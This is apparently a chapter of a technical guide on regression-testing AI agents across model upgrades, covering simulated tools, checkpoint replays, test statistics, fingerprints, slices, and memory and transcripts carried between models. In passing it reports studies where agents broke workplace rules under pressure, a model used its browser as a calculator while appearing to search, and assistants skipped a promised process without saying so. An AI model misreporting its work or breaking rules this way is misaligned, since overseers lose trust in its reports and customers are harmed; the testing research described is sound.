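A live model therefore needs tools that can answer calls nobody recorded. For the shop, the best choice is probably a sandbox with the shop's real refund code, a copy of its database and a fake payment provider. If the new model requests a refund of $38.00, the sandbox records that refund. The copy has to match the database as it was at the time of the original run. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes the training of a model for office work, uses a replayed state only if fingerprints of its files and services match the originals.

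When a sandbox is impractical, another language model can simulate the tools' responses. *Firefly* (2026) returns the recorded response when a call exactly matches a recorded one, and uses a model to write the response when the call differs in a minor detail, such as the requested file format. The simulator in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, has no database. It generates fictional customer data that fits each tool's format and is meant to stay consistent throughout the conversation.

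Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how convincing simulated tool results can be, using about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by the company's own employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to predict, so a second model simulated the tools. The simulator had the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. A third model then had to tell a real run from a simulated one. It wrongly chose the simulated run as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

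This doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when the shop would most need the simulator. If the simulator wrongly returns "refund failed", the new model may try again, and the second refund will look like the model's fault. Running the old model in the same simulator helps to separate the simulator's errors from the new model's. When Williams and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use.

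### One step from an old checkpoint

The shop can avoid simulated tools by testing a single decision. It takes the checkpoint from just before the payment, when the model has read the order and the policy, and sends the saved prompt to the new model. The harness records the next action the model proposes but doesn't run it. The test needs no tool results, so there is no risk that recorded results won't match the new model's actions. Repeating this a thousand times with each model might give the following (invented) counts.

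| Proposed next action | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund 38.00 | 990 | 902 |
| Refund 4417.00 | 5 | 1 |
| Look up the order again | 3 | 95 |
| Anything else | 2 | 2 |

If the test accepts only a refund of $38.00, the new model scores lower than the old one, 90.2% against 99.0%, because the test counts a harmless second lookup of the order as a failure. The new model proposed the wrong payment only once, against five times for the old model, though it would take a statistical test to tell whether that difference is more than chance. The shop should therefore decide which actions are acceptable before it sees the counts. To find out what the new model does after the second lookup, the shop has to let the run continue in a sandbox.

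The shop also has to run the old model again on the recorded failures, because it chose those runs only after the old model had failed in them. Suppose the new model runs once on each of 50 recorded failures and gets 49 right. If each failure was a one-in-200 accident, the old model would probably get all 50 right on a second try. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which looks for the step that caused a failure, includes a similar control. It replaces a suspect action and lets the agent continue, then restores the same point, repeats the original action and lets the agent continue again.

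*AgentAssay* (2026) points out that stored runs of the old version can serve as the baseline, so only the new version has to run. This halves the cost but assumes nothing else has changed. *NovaFabric* (2026) treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment, because such models drift. It is safer to sample both models in the same week, before the provider retires the old one.

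The test should also use the agent's normal prompt and tools. *SameFact* (2026) compares asking a model to approve or stop one proposed action with letting it choose its next action freely from the same state, and finds that the same safety facts can lead to different responses depending on the interface. A shop that asks the new model "Should this refund go ahead?" is testing how well the model reviews a proposed refund, which may differ from how it acts when it handles the refund itself.

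The best evidence on single-step tests comes from chat. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took old ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a new one. They then compared the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. They report a median error of a factor of 1.5 and say the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

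For GPT-5.4, however, its estimates were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst was off by a factor of 21. It was for how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, where the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the test setup and the real service. That is a good reason for the shop to run its saved prompts through the same harness and settings as its customers' requests.

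A single-step test also lets the old model influence the new one, because the saved prompt contains the old model's plan and the results of the lookups it chose. The new model may carry on in the same way. If it had handled the request from the start, it might have skipped the policy check and never reached this checkpoint. The shop can catch that only by running the new model on whole requests in the sandbox, starting from the customer's first message.

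## Telling a regression from random variation

In the single-step test, the old model proposed the $4,417.00 refund five times in 1,000 and the new model once. If the two models had the same error rate, six errors would still split at least that unevenly in about 22% of such tests, so the shop can't conclude that the new model is more careful. Second lookups rose from 3 to 95. That change is far too large to be chance, but an extra lookup does no obvious harm, so neither result shows a regression.

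### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly, and the shop wants to notice if an upgrade lowers this to 80%. It first chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and is commonly 5%. The power is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and is commonly 80%. The standard formula then gives the number of runs per version:

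n = (z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates (0.9 and 0.8), and p̄ is their average. The chosen error rates set z_α to 1.96 and z_β to 0.84. The formula gives about 199 runs per version, or nearly 400 in total.

The number drops to about 155 runs per version if the test checks only for a decline. *AgentAssay*, a March 2026 paper about an open-source tool for regression-testing agents, uses this one-sided version. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 686 runs per version with the two-sided test, and detecting a doubling of the lamp error from one refund in 200 to one in 100 takes about 4,700.

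A small test can make a bad upgrade look safe. If the old version gets 18 of 20 requests right and the new one gets 16, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.66), but the results are also compatible with a fall in accuracy of about 30 percentage points.

To avoid this mistake, *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the success rate and compares it with a threshold. If the threshold is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 runs gets an inconclusive verdict, because its interval runs from 79% to 96%. The verdict is still inconclusive at 90 of 100. At 180 of 200, the whole interval is above 85%, so the agent passes.

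The variety of requests also matters. If the shop runs one request 199 times, it learns a lot about that request and little about the others. Running 20 requests ten times each is better, but the shop would still learn less about next month's customers than it would from 200 different requests.

### Tasks that the new version loses

Even a precise average can hide negative flips. Here two versions each solve 85 of 100 tasks.

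| | New version solves it | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version solves it | 77 | 8 |
| Old version fails | 8 | 7 |

The new version has lost eight tasks and gained eight others.

However, one run per task isn't enough to show that these flips are real. If both versions solve a task 90% of the time, the old one will succeed and the new one fail in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of paired runs. A hundred such tasks would produce about nine apparent losses and nine apparent gains even if the agent hadn't changed.

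The shop can check whether a lost task is a regression by running it several more times with both versions and leaving out the original pair of runs, which it selected because they differed. If the old version solves the task in all ten new runs, eight successes in ten for the new version would be little evidence of a regression, but three would be hard to explain by chance, even after allowing for the shop having checked eight tasks.

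Real updates produce many flips. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of open models after fine-tuning each version on the same tasks. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, barely changed between Llama 1 and Llama 2 (72.74% against 72.91%), yet 10.27% of the questions were negative flips. Sampling can't explain them, because the test takes whichever option the model rates as most likely. Some may come from the fine-tuning, since training the same model twice can change individual answers.

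A clear improvement can come with losses too. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same update raised accuracy from 24.45% to 33.09%, but the new version failed on about a third of the problems the old one had solved.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, because users learn to work around familiar mistakes. A new kind of mistake can also get past validator rules the shop wrote for the old ones.

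The proposed remedy is to train a small set of extra weights for the new model. When the model being trained predicts the wrong next token, it learns to imitate the old model, and otherwise it learns to imitate the new one. This removed about 40% of the negative flips in the HellaSwag example. The method requires access to the weights of both models, so a company that uses a hosted model can't apply it.

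Testing would be cheaper if a team could predict which tasks will flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such predictors in updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They count flips as a share of the tasks the old version solved, which gives 8 of 85 (9.4%) in the table above, compared with 8% under Echterhoff's definition. They score each predictor by how often it ranks a flipped task as riskier than an unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5.

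On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the new model's lack of confidence in its answer scored 0.82 to 0.85 as a predictor of regressions among questions the old model had answered correctly. In live use, nobody knows which questions those are. Over all questions, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions both versions get wrong. For code and harder maths, comparing the probabilities the two models gave to the same text helped more often, but no signal worked for every update. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, the old model's confidence was close to useless, at 0.44 to 0.64. A team therefore can't limit its tests to tasks on which the old model had low confidence.

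Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. The clearest success was a net gain of 1.8 percentage points on HumanEval, or about three of its 164 problems, but they chose the signal after seeing the results. They didn't test agents, and most of their signals need internal values that hosted models don't expose. For now, a team has to run the tasks to find its flips.

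### Stopping a test early

A test of 199 runs is wasteful if the new version fails the first ten. But a team that checks an ordinary significance test after every few runs, and stops as soon as it finds a difference, will get far more than 5% false alarms. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every run and still controls the error rates. After s successes and f failures, the shop computes

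L = (p₁ / p₀)^s × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))^f

where p₀ is the success rate without a regression (0.9) and p₁ is the rate with one (0.8). L is the number of times more probable the results are at 80% than at 90%. The test has two stopping bounds:

- If L ≥ (1 − β) / α, stop and report a regression.
- If L ≤ β / (1 − α), stop without one.

Here α is the chance of a false alarm and β is the chance of missing a real fall. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the bounds are 16 and about 0.21. Each failure doubles L, and each success multiplies it by 8/9. Four failures at the start bring L to 16, so the test ends and detects a regression. Fourteen straight successes bring it down to 0.19, so the test ends without detecting one. The test continues while L is between the bounds. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 37 runs on average if the true rate is 90% and 43 if it is 80%.

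The sequential test needs fewer than 199 runs mainly because it compares the new version with a fixed 90%, as if the shop knew the old version's success rate exactly. A fixed-length test that made the same assumption would need only about 69 runs, so stopping early accounts for the smaller part of the reduction.

*AgentAssay* uses this variant, with a fixed threshold in place of the old version. An inaccurate threshold makes the result unreliable. Suppose the shop sets it at 90% because the old version succeeded in 45 of 50 runs, but the true success rate is 82%. The test will then report a regression about two-thirds of the time even if the agent hasn't changed. The paper's worked example also understates the number of runs. With β at 10%, it gives 109 for the fixed-length test and 34 for the sequential test of a regressed agent, but the paper's formulas give about 190 and 54.

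The tool also has a "warm start", which counts earlier results as evidence about the new version. The error rates then hold only if the two versions' success rates differ by at most half the drop the test is meant to detect, which comes close to assuming there is no regression.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. *AgentAssay* warns that some providers cache responses to identical requests, so fourteen successes in a row could be one success returned fourteen times. The shop should also shuffle the tasks, because a few early failures can end the test if the hardest requests come first.

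### Comparing whole runs

A pass-or-fail result discards nearly everything in the trajectory. *AgentAssay* tries to learn more from each run with a "behavioural fingerprint", a list of 14 numbers computed from the trajectory. They describe:

- how often the agent used each tool and each type of action;
- the number of steps, and how deeply they nest and branch;
- the length and complexity of the final output;
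- errors, and how often the agent recovered from them;
- total cost and cost per step.

The tool then compares the average fingerprints of the two versions with Hotelling's T-squared test:

T² = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × dᵀ S⁻¹ d

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the two average fingerprints, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within each version. Dividing by S gives less weight to features that vary a lot anyway and prevents double counting of features that rise and fall together, such as steps and cost.

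With a single feature, T² is the square of the t-statistic. Suppose each version succeeds in all 50 of its runs, so the pass-or-fail results are identical, but the average number of steps rises from 4.0 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Then T² is 25 × 0.5² = 6.25, and a value at least this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

But these features would miss the lamp refund. A run that pays $4,417.00 uses the same tools in the same number of steps as one that pays $38.00. The fingerprint also counts tools without recording their order, so paying before checking the policy doesn't change it.

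Keeping plans, validator results and checkpoints as separate records lets a program compute better features. It can use the plan to compute the share of declared steps that occurred in order and the number of revisions. The validator's records give the rejection rate for each rule and how often the proposal after a rejection passed. Checkpoints from before and after a payment give the refund as a multiple of the order's balance, which is 1 for a correct full refund and 116 for the lamp. If the harness had saved only free text, another model would have to extract these values, and its mistakes could look like changes in the agent.

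A team still has to choose and weigh the features carefully. Before the comparison, *AgentAssay* compresses the fingerprints to the few combinations of features that vary most. A rejection that occurs in one run in 200 hardly varies, so this step could remove it. Testing such rare events separately is safer.

### The evidence for fingerprints

*AgentAssay*'s main claims are that it cuts testing costs by 78 to 100%, and that fingerprints have 86% detection power where pass-or-fail testing has 0%. Both come from an experiment that tested four models and three kinds of agent (shopping, customer support and coding) in ten combinations. Five methods each made 25 checks per combination, for 1,250 checks in total.

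| Method | Runs per check | Cost per check | Saving | Reported power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | none | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 77.6% | 0% |
| Sequential test and fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 79.5% | 86% |
| The same, with a budget fitted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | $0.058 | 79.7% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | $0.000 | 100% | 94% |

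The 0% is misleading. Every agent succeeded in every run and the experiment introduced no regression, so a pass-or-fail test that found no fall in success gave the correct result.

The 86% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Detection power is the share of real changes that a test finds, and this experiment had no known changes to count. Some of the detections may have been false alarms. A better experiment would damage some agents on purpose and leave others alone, then count alarms in both groups. According to the paper, experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the power of fingerprints as 79% in one place and that of the full system as 98% in another.

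The 78% reduction in runs holds for these agents, but it is close to a best case. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs every time because an agent that never fails always reaches the lower bound after the same number of successes. With the threshold set at 90% and the same error rates, the test would need about 54 runs on average for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

The 100% saving doesn't apply to regression testing. The full system reached its verdicts using only stored runs, which, by the paper's theorem, can replace fresh runs of the old version but not of the new one.

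The tasks were also very short, with average runs of 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, about the length of a single reply. The paper projects savings of 5 to 20 times for larger agents, but that projection relies partly on replacing some runs of the real model with runs of a cheaper one, which Song's method doesn't allow.

Sequential testing therefore rests on solid mathematics, while fingerprints are a plausible idea that still needs a proper test.

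### When a change is harmful

Hotelling's test detects a difference in any direction, so an improvement can trigger it as easily as a fault. After an alarm, someone has to find out what changed and whether it matters, because the same change in the refund agent's behaviour can have a harmless cause or a worrying one.

| Change after the upgrade | Possible harmless cause | Possible harmful cause | Where to look |
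| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More order lookups | the model double-checks the total | it repeats a lookup that keeps failing | tool results |
| One step fewer per run | it sends one message where it used to send two | it skips the policy check | plan and tool calls |
| More rejected proposals | the shop has made a rule stricter | the model proposes more wrong amounts | rule versions in the decision records |
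| Fewer refunds | fewer customers qualify | it refuses valid requests | eligible orders without a refund |

An extra lookup may be harmless for one shop and too slow or expensive for another, so teams need to decide before the test how much change they will accept.

In *AgentAssay*, a team sets the lowest acceptable success rate, the smallest fall that matters, the two error rates and a cap on the number of runs. The new version can go live if every scenario passes and the tests cover enough of the agent's tools and behaviour. A failure blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person for review. The paper recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario for detecting falls of 15 points or more. Detecting a fall from 90% to 75% takes about 26 runs on average by the paper's formula, so many checks would reach the cap without a conclusive result.

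When comparing two versions, the tool reports a "fail" only if the fall is statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall that matters to the team. If the team sets this threshold at 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10, the measured fall will be below 10 about half the time. The tool will therefore report a "fail" in only about half of these cases, and most of the others will be inconclusive. The paper claims higher statistical power, but the size condition makes that impossible. To catch 10-point falls reliably, a team would need to set the threshold lower.

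A sensible tolerance also depends on how much harm a failure does. If a shop handles a thousand refund requests a day, a two-point fall in the success rate means 20 more failures a day. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% would take about 3,800 runs per version, so if staff can fix each failure in a few minutes, the shop may prefer to accept the risk.

Wrong payments need a separate and much stricter limit, and testing alone can't enforce it. If the new version makes no wrong payments in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or ten a day. The shop would need about 3,000 runs without a wrong payment to bring that upper bound down to one in a thousand. It is better to block such payments with a validator rule and test that the rule works.

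### Testing by slices

An overall average can hide a serious fall in performance on one kind of request. Suppose the shop tests 1,000 requests, of which 50 are partial refunds.

| Requests | Old version correct | New version correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial refunds (50) | 45 | 30 |
| Everything else (950) | 855 | 875 |
| Total (1,000) | 900 | 905 |

Overall success improves slightly, but success on partial refunds falls from 90% to 60%. Results for single requests would be too noisy to reveal this pattern reliably.

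Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose testing at this middle level. They call a group of similar tasks a slice. The shop can define its slices by hand, but it may not know in advance which requests belong together. CASPER forms slices from the old version's logs and then looks for the ones that an update has probably harmed:

1. It runs every task with the old version and measures the agent's behaviour. One measure numbers the stages of a coding job from setup to submission, then averages how far the agent moves between stages at each turn. A low value suggests that the agent is stuck, and a high one that it keeps jumping back and forth.
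2. An evolutionary search generates many possible groupings. It favours slices in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly succeeded or mostly failed.
3. After an update, the new version runs a few representative tasks from each slice. A model trained on the old logs estimates from the new ones whether failure has become more likely.
4. The team tests the slices with the largest estimated increase first.

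On software repair tasks, CASPER found harmed slices earlier than a random order did, for every dataset and testing budget in the study. Its slices were also more consistent in success or failure than those from two standard clustering methods. However, a random order is an easy baseline to beat. One of CASPER's measures also compares the files the agent edited with those in the known correct fix, and many applications have no such answer.

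Testing each slice separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 unchanged slices and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is 64%. *AgentAssay* corrects for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. The smallest of the 20 p-values has to be at most 0.05/20, the next at most 0.05/19, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. This limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, but detecting a real fall in any slice then takes more runs.

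### Running fewer tasks

Large test suites are expensive to run on coding agents because an agent may take many steps on each task. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of tasks that would give nearly the same success rate as the full benchmark. They used 31,779 recorded trajectories from 58 benchmark runs, including repeated runs of one agent, runs with different models or settings, and runs of different agents.

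Their method first groups the tasks by their results in a recent full run. It removes phrases such as "tests passed" from the trajectories, because these reveal the result, and converts the remaining text into vectors so that similar trajectories are close together. It then picks the tasks nearest the centre of each group. When the subset contained 10% of the tasks, the median gap between its success rate and the full benchmark's stayed below 5%. Six runs with different models and settings would use 345 million tokens instead of 3.44 billion.

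Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from grouping tasks by past results. Sampling at random from these groups cut the median error by 31 to 51% compared with plain random sampling, while choosing tasks by their trajectories lowered the average error by only another 3 to 11%. Using trajectories mainly protects against an unlucky sample. The method's worst error was 38 to 46% smaller than the error from a bad random draw (the 95th percentile). A team that can't analyse trajectories can still get much of the benefit from grouping alone.

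A subset is useful for frequent, rough checks while engineers are still changing the agent. Its error of up to 5% is too large to detect a fall of two or three points, and negative flips among the tasks left out go undetected. Ayyad and colleagues also choose typical tasks by design, whereas a shop's most expensive incidents are often unusual. The test for order 4417 should run every time, even if it isn't in the subset.

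## The same memory and rules under a different model

A company that replaces the model in a working agent usually keeps the agent's stored text. The refund agent would keep its role description, its notes about past customers and the refund policy, and the shop would expect it to behave as before. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* by changing the model while keeping the stored text fixed.

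They write an agent as

A = (M, Σ, P)

An agent can be described as (M, Σ, P). M is the model. Σ (sigma) is the stored state that the company controls, such as a persona and memories of past work. P is the interaction protocol, meaning the task, the prompt format and the scenario. An upgrade replaces M with M′ and leaves Σ and P unchanged. Kang and colleagues call the result "identity drift" if behaviour changes more than it does between two sessions of the same (M, Σ, P). To measure that ordinary variation, they ran every agent a second time in a fresh session, a control they call "reload".

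### Twelve regulated domains under pressure

The three models were GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all open-weight and from different developers. The tasks came from PACT, a benchmark of workplace decisions in which following the rules is inconvenient. Kang and colleagues took one scenario from each of 12 regulated domains and used eight versions of each, for a total of 96 items. Each version combined one of four pressure conditions (none, a deadline, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule doesn't apply) with one of two kinds of prompt (the rules alone, or the rules with an explicit order to comply).

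Each run had three turns:

1. Before showing the scenario, the researchers asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. The agent read the scenario and chose from a list of options.
3. A follow-up message challenged the choice, and the agent decided again.

A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the stated commitment from 1 to 5 and judged whether each choice complied with the rules. Every model went through four conditions:

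- Baseline: the agent had a persona, which said that rules are non-negotiable, and a memory of three occasions when it had resisted pressure.
- Reload: the same setup ran again in a fresh session.
- Naked: the agent had no persona or memory, but the domain's rules stayed in the prompt.
- Anchored: the baseline setup also included a note telling the agent that its backend had changed and its identity had not.

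With five seeds per item, this came to 3 × 4 × 96 × 5 = 5,760 runs.

After the challenge, Gemma complied in 97.1% of baseline runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Reloading the same model changed these rates by at most 0.8 percentage points.

| Models swapped | Difference in compliance | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 |
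| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 |

The differences between Gemma and the other two models are statistically significant, but the difference between GLM and DeepSeek is not. Moving from Gemma to GLM would be a regression for a company, with violations roughly doubling from 2.9% to 6.2%.

The persona and memory had a large effect on one model and almost none on the others.

| Model | Compliance without persona and memory | Compliance with them | Effect (95% interval) |
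| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) |
| GLM | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) |

Gemma complied least often of the three models without the stored text and most often with it. A company therefore needs to test a new model with its own persona and memory loaded, since a comparison of the bare models would have ranked Gemma last. The note about the changed backend did not significantly affect compliance for any model, so there is no evidence that telling an agent to stay the same helps.

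### How firm the drift is

The effect of the stored text on Gemma is much better supported than the drift between models. Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the interval for the drift between Gemma and DeepSeek barely excludes zero. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, neither drift result would remain significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, though the one for GLM and Gemma comes close. The 5.8-point effect of the stored text on Gemma would easily remain significant.

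The reload control is also less precise than its tiny measured changes suggest. Their intervals reach as far as 3.4 points, about the size of the drift. Each condition's 480 runs came from only 12 scenarios, so they provide less information than runs of 480 different scenarios would.

The apparent match between GLM and DeepSeek is also fragile because the study excludes final answers that the judge could not classify, which were 13 to 20 of GLM's 480 in each condition. If all of these were violations, GLM's compliance would be about 90 or 91%, and the two models would no longer look interchangeable. The judge may also have scored some models' styles more leniently than others.

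Multiple-choice items can also hide differences, because two agents that pick the same option might have done the work differently. Since every model received the same fixed text, the "drift" is calculated the same way as a comparison of two models under one prompt. In a real agent, the old model would have written much of the memory itself.

A model swap can produce gaps much larger than two or three points. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports compliance rates that spanned 46 points across twelve models under identical conditions. When the prompt had no explicit mandate to comply, deadline pressure reduced compliance to 9% or lower in all twelve. The experiment by Kang and colleagues found rates above 90%. Different scenarios and scoring may explain part of the difference, but a company can't assume that a swap will affect its own system as little as it did in that experiment.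 Successive versions of one model might also differ less than the experiment's models from three developers, but it did not test successive versions.

### Promises and actions

Before they saw the scenario, all three models stated a strong or absolute commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the persona. Their average scores in the baseline condition were between 4.90 and 4.98 out of 5. They then broke the rules in 2.9% (Gemma), 5.5% (DeepSeek) and 6.2% (GLM) of baseline runs.

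Every agent made the promise, so it could not be used to distinguish the runs that complied from those that didn't. Kang and colleagues point out that their question was general and that asking an agent to recall the policy for a specific scenario might reveal differences between the models, but they did not try this.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) found a wider gap when the rules cover how to do a job. In thirteen experiments with 2,031 sessions, assistants promised to follow a required process, then didn't follow it and didn't say so. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, the gap between promise and behaviour reached 100 percentage points. The paper recommends logging tool calls by default in regulated fields.

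Asking a candidate model whether it will respect the 30-day limit won't teach the shop anything, because the answer will almost certainly be yes. The shop needs to test the model with an insistent customer on day 36 and check which tool call the model proposes.

### Notes that one model wrote and another reads

A real agent's memory grows over months, and often the model itself writes it. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, studied what happens when a new model inherits it. They compared four formats:

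- Full transcript: the model reads the entire history.
- Retrieval: software cuts the history into chunks, and a search picks the eight that best match each question.
- Notes: a model compresses the history into plain-language summaries of at most 128 kibibytes.
- Fixed-schema claims: a model fills in records with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", where the list of allowed relations is set in advance.

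The 48 histories were artificial, and each had 160 questions about facts, changes over time, contradictions, aliases and relations that take several steps to follow. The answers were random codes, so no model could know them from training and a program could score them exactly. The two models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small and old by late 2026. Each model wrote notes and claims, then answered questions from its own store and from the other model's.

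| Format | Llama, own store | Llama, Qwen's store | Qwen, own store | Qwen, Llama's store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | 37.6% | 47.5% | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-schema claims | 84.6% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Qwen lost 13.3 points when it used Llama's notes instead of its own, and Llama gained 9.9 points from using Qwen's. Before the main runs, Goyal and Ray had predicted that inherited notes would lower scores by more than five points on average. They did not find an average loss that large because Qwen's loss and Llama's gain nearly cancelled out, which is a good reason for a company to test the specific model switch it plans to make.

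The table also shows that upgrading to a better model can make an agent slightly worse if it keeps the old model's notes. Replacing Llama with Qwen raises accuracy from 71.2% to 91.1% when the model reads the full transcript, but lowers it from 37.6% to 33.9% when the model reads Llama's notes. With fixed-schema claims, the same replacement raises accuracy from 84.6% to 98.8%.

Qwen's trouble with Llama's notes seems to come from missing content rather than writing style. In a calibration test, Qwen's notes preserved 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's longer notes preserved only 64.5%. When Goyal and Ray supplied the right evidence at each stage in turn, they traced about 80% of the errors with notes to the writing stage. Having the new model rewrite the old notes in its own style slightly lowered accuracy. However, that test was incomplete because Llama's rewrites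 reached only 42% of the intended notes and often dropped exact identifiers, so style may still matter a little.

A later model can't recover information from a note that left it out. Goyal and Ray tried to bring inherited notes up to 90% of the accuracy of notes the new model would have written itself. Rewriting the old notes alone did not reach that target for any history in either direction. With the original transcripts, Qwen reached it for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama reached it for none, because it hit its output limit before finishing. Transcripts are therefore worth keeping where privacy rules allow, but a company should check that its chosen model can use them.

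Retrieval does not depend on which model wrote the memory, but it can fail when its embedding model is upgraded. The embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. When Goyal and Ray replaced an old embedding model with a newer version, accuracy rose by 11.9 points if they converted every chunk with the new one, but by only 5.0 points if they converted half. The old and new lists had the same length, so the database accepted the mixture without an error.

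### What a fixed schema gains and loses

A schema takes most of the decisions about what to record away from the model. Consider two ways of remembering the corrected lamp refund:

> Note: The customer was unhappy about the lamp but polite. Refund sorted out.
>
> Claims: order 4417, refund amount, 38.00; order 4417, refund date, 10 May; order 4417, source, event 7.

A model that reads only the note next year can't determine how much the shop paid. The claims contain the amount, the date and a pointer to the event log. A program can compare them with the payment ledger or reject a record with a missing field. If two models fill in the same form from the same history, a program can also list every value on which they differ.

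However, a schema holds only the kinds of information its designers anticipated. If this customer said she would prefer a replacement next time, and the schema had no relation for preferences, the agent wouldn't store that. The shop could add a free-text field for everything else, but what gets written there would again depend on the model.

Goyal and Ray's results somewhat overstate how well the schema works. They built it from the fields of their artificial events, so it fitted the questions unusually well, and the agent queried the claims differently from the notes. The small gap between the two writer models is still informative, because both had to extract the values themselves. Most of what matters in a refund already has a field, but a schema would probably lose the important part of a coding agent's memory of why a team rejected a design.

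### Old transcripts and old habits

Giving the new model the full transcript preserves facts that notes may lose. But the transcript also contains hundreds of examples of how the old model worked, and the new model tends to copy them.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, swapped models partway through sequences of related tasks, such as a series of purchases that had to fit together. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the small model's transcript, it did both nearly as rarely. It completed an average of 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full transcript and 29.9% with summaries of the earlier sessions, both below its result when it handled every session itself. In the opposite direction, the small model completed 28.6% with the large model's full transcript and 14.7%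 with summaries. Across the model pairs, a weaker model's full transcript generally lowered the new model's success compared with handling every session itself, and a stronger model's transcript raised it. Both effects were smaller but persisted among runs with matching successes and failures before the swap, so inherited mistakes don't fully explain them.

The summaries in that experiment came from the larger Qwen model, which fits Goyal and Ray's finding that the quality of the writer matters.

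In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in coding agents. They had a cheaper model start on a bug from SWE-bench Verified, then handed the work to a stronger one. They tested handoffs from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 and from GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol.

| What the stronger model received | Claude: bugs fixed | GPT: bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The full transcript and the edited files | 69.2% | 67.5% |
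| Only the edited files | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Nothing, because it did the whole task itself | 79.2% | 83.7% |

When the stronger model handed over to the weaker one, removing the transcript reduced success in both pairs. In the Claude pair, discarding the weaker model's work and starting again cost $0.90 per task, while continuing from its transcript cost $1.61.

An upgrade usually replaces a weaker model with a stronger one, and this is the case in which carrying over the old model's transcript does harm. The shop can store the old transcripts for rebuilding memory and have the new model start fresh conversations with the structured facts in its prompt. The two studies also suggest that testing the new model on a single decision from an old checkpoint can make it look more like its predecessor than it will be in regular use.

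### Changes between versions of one family

Moving to the next version of the same model might seem safer than moving to another developer's model. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, compared seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, on 25 programming prompts. The code for database queries and logins stayed mostly stable, but formats did not:

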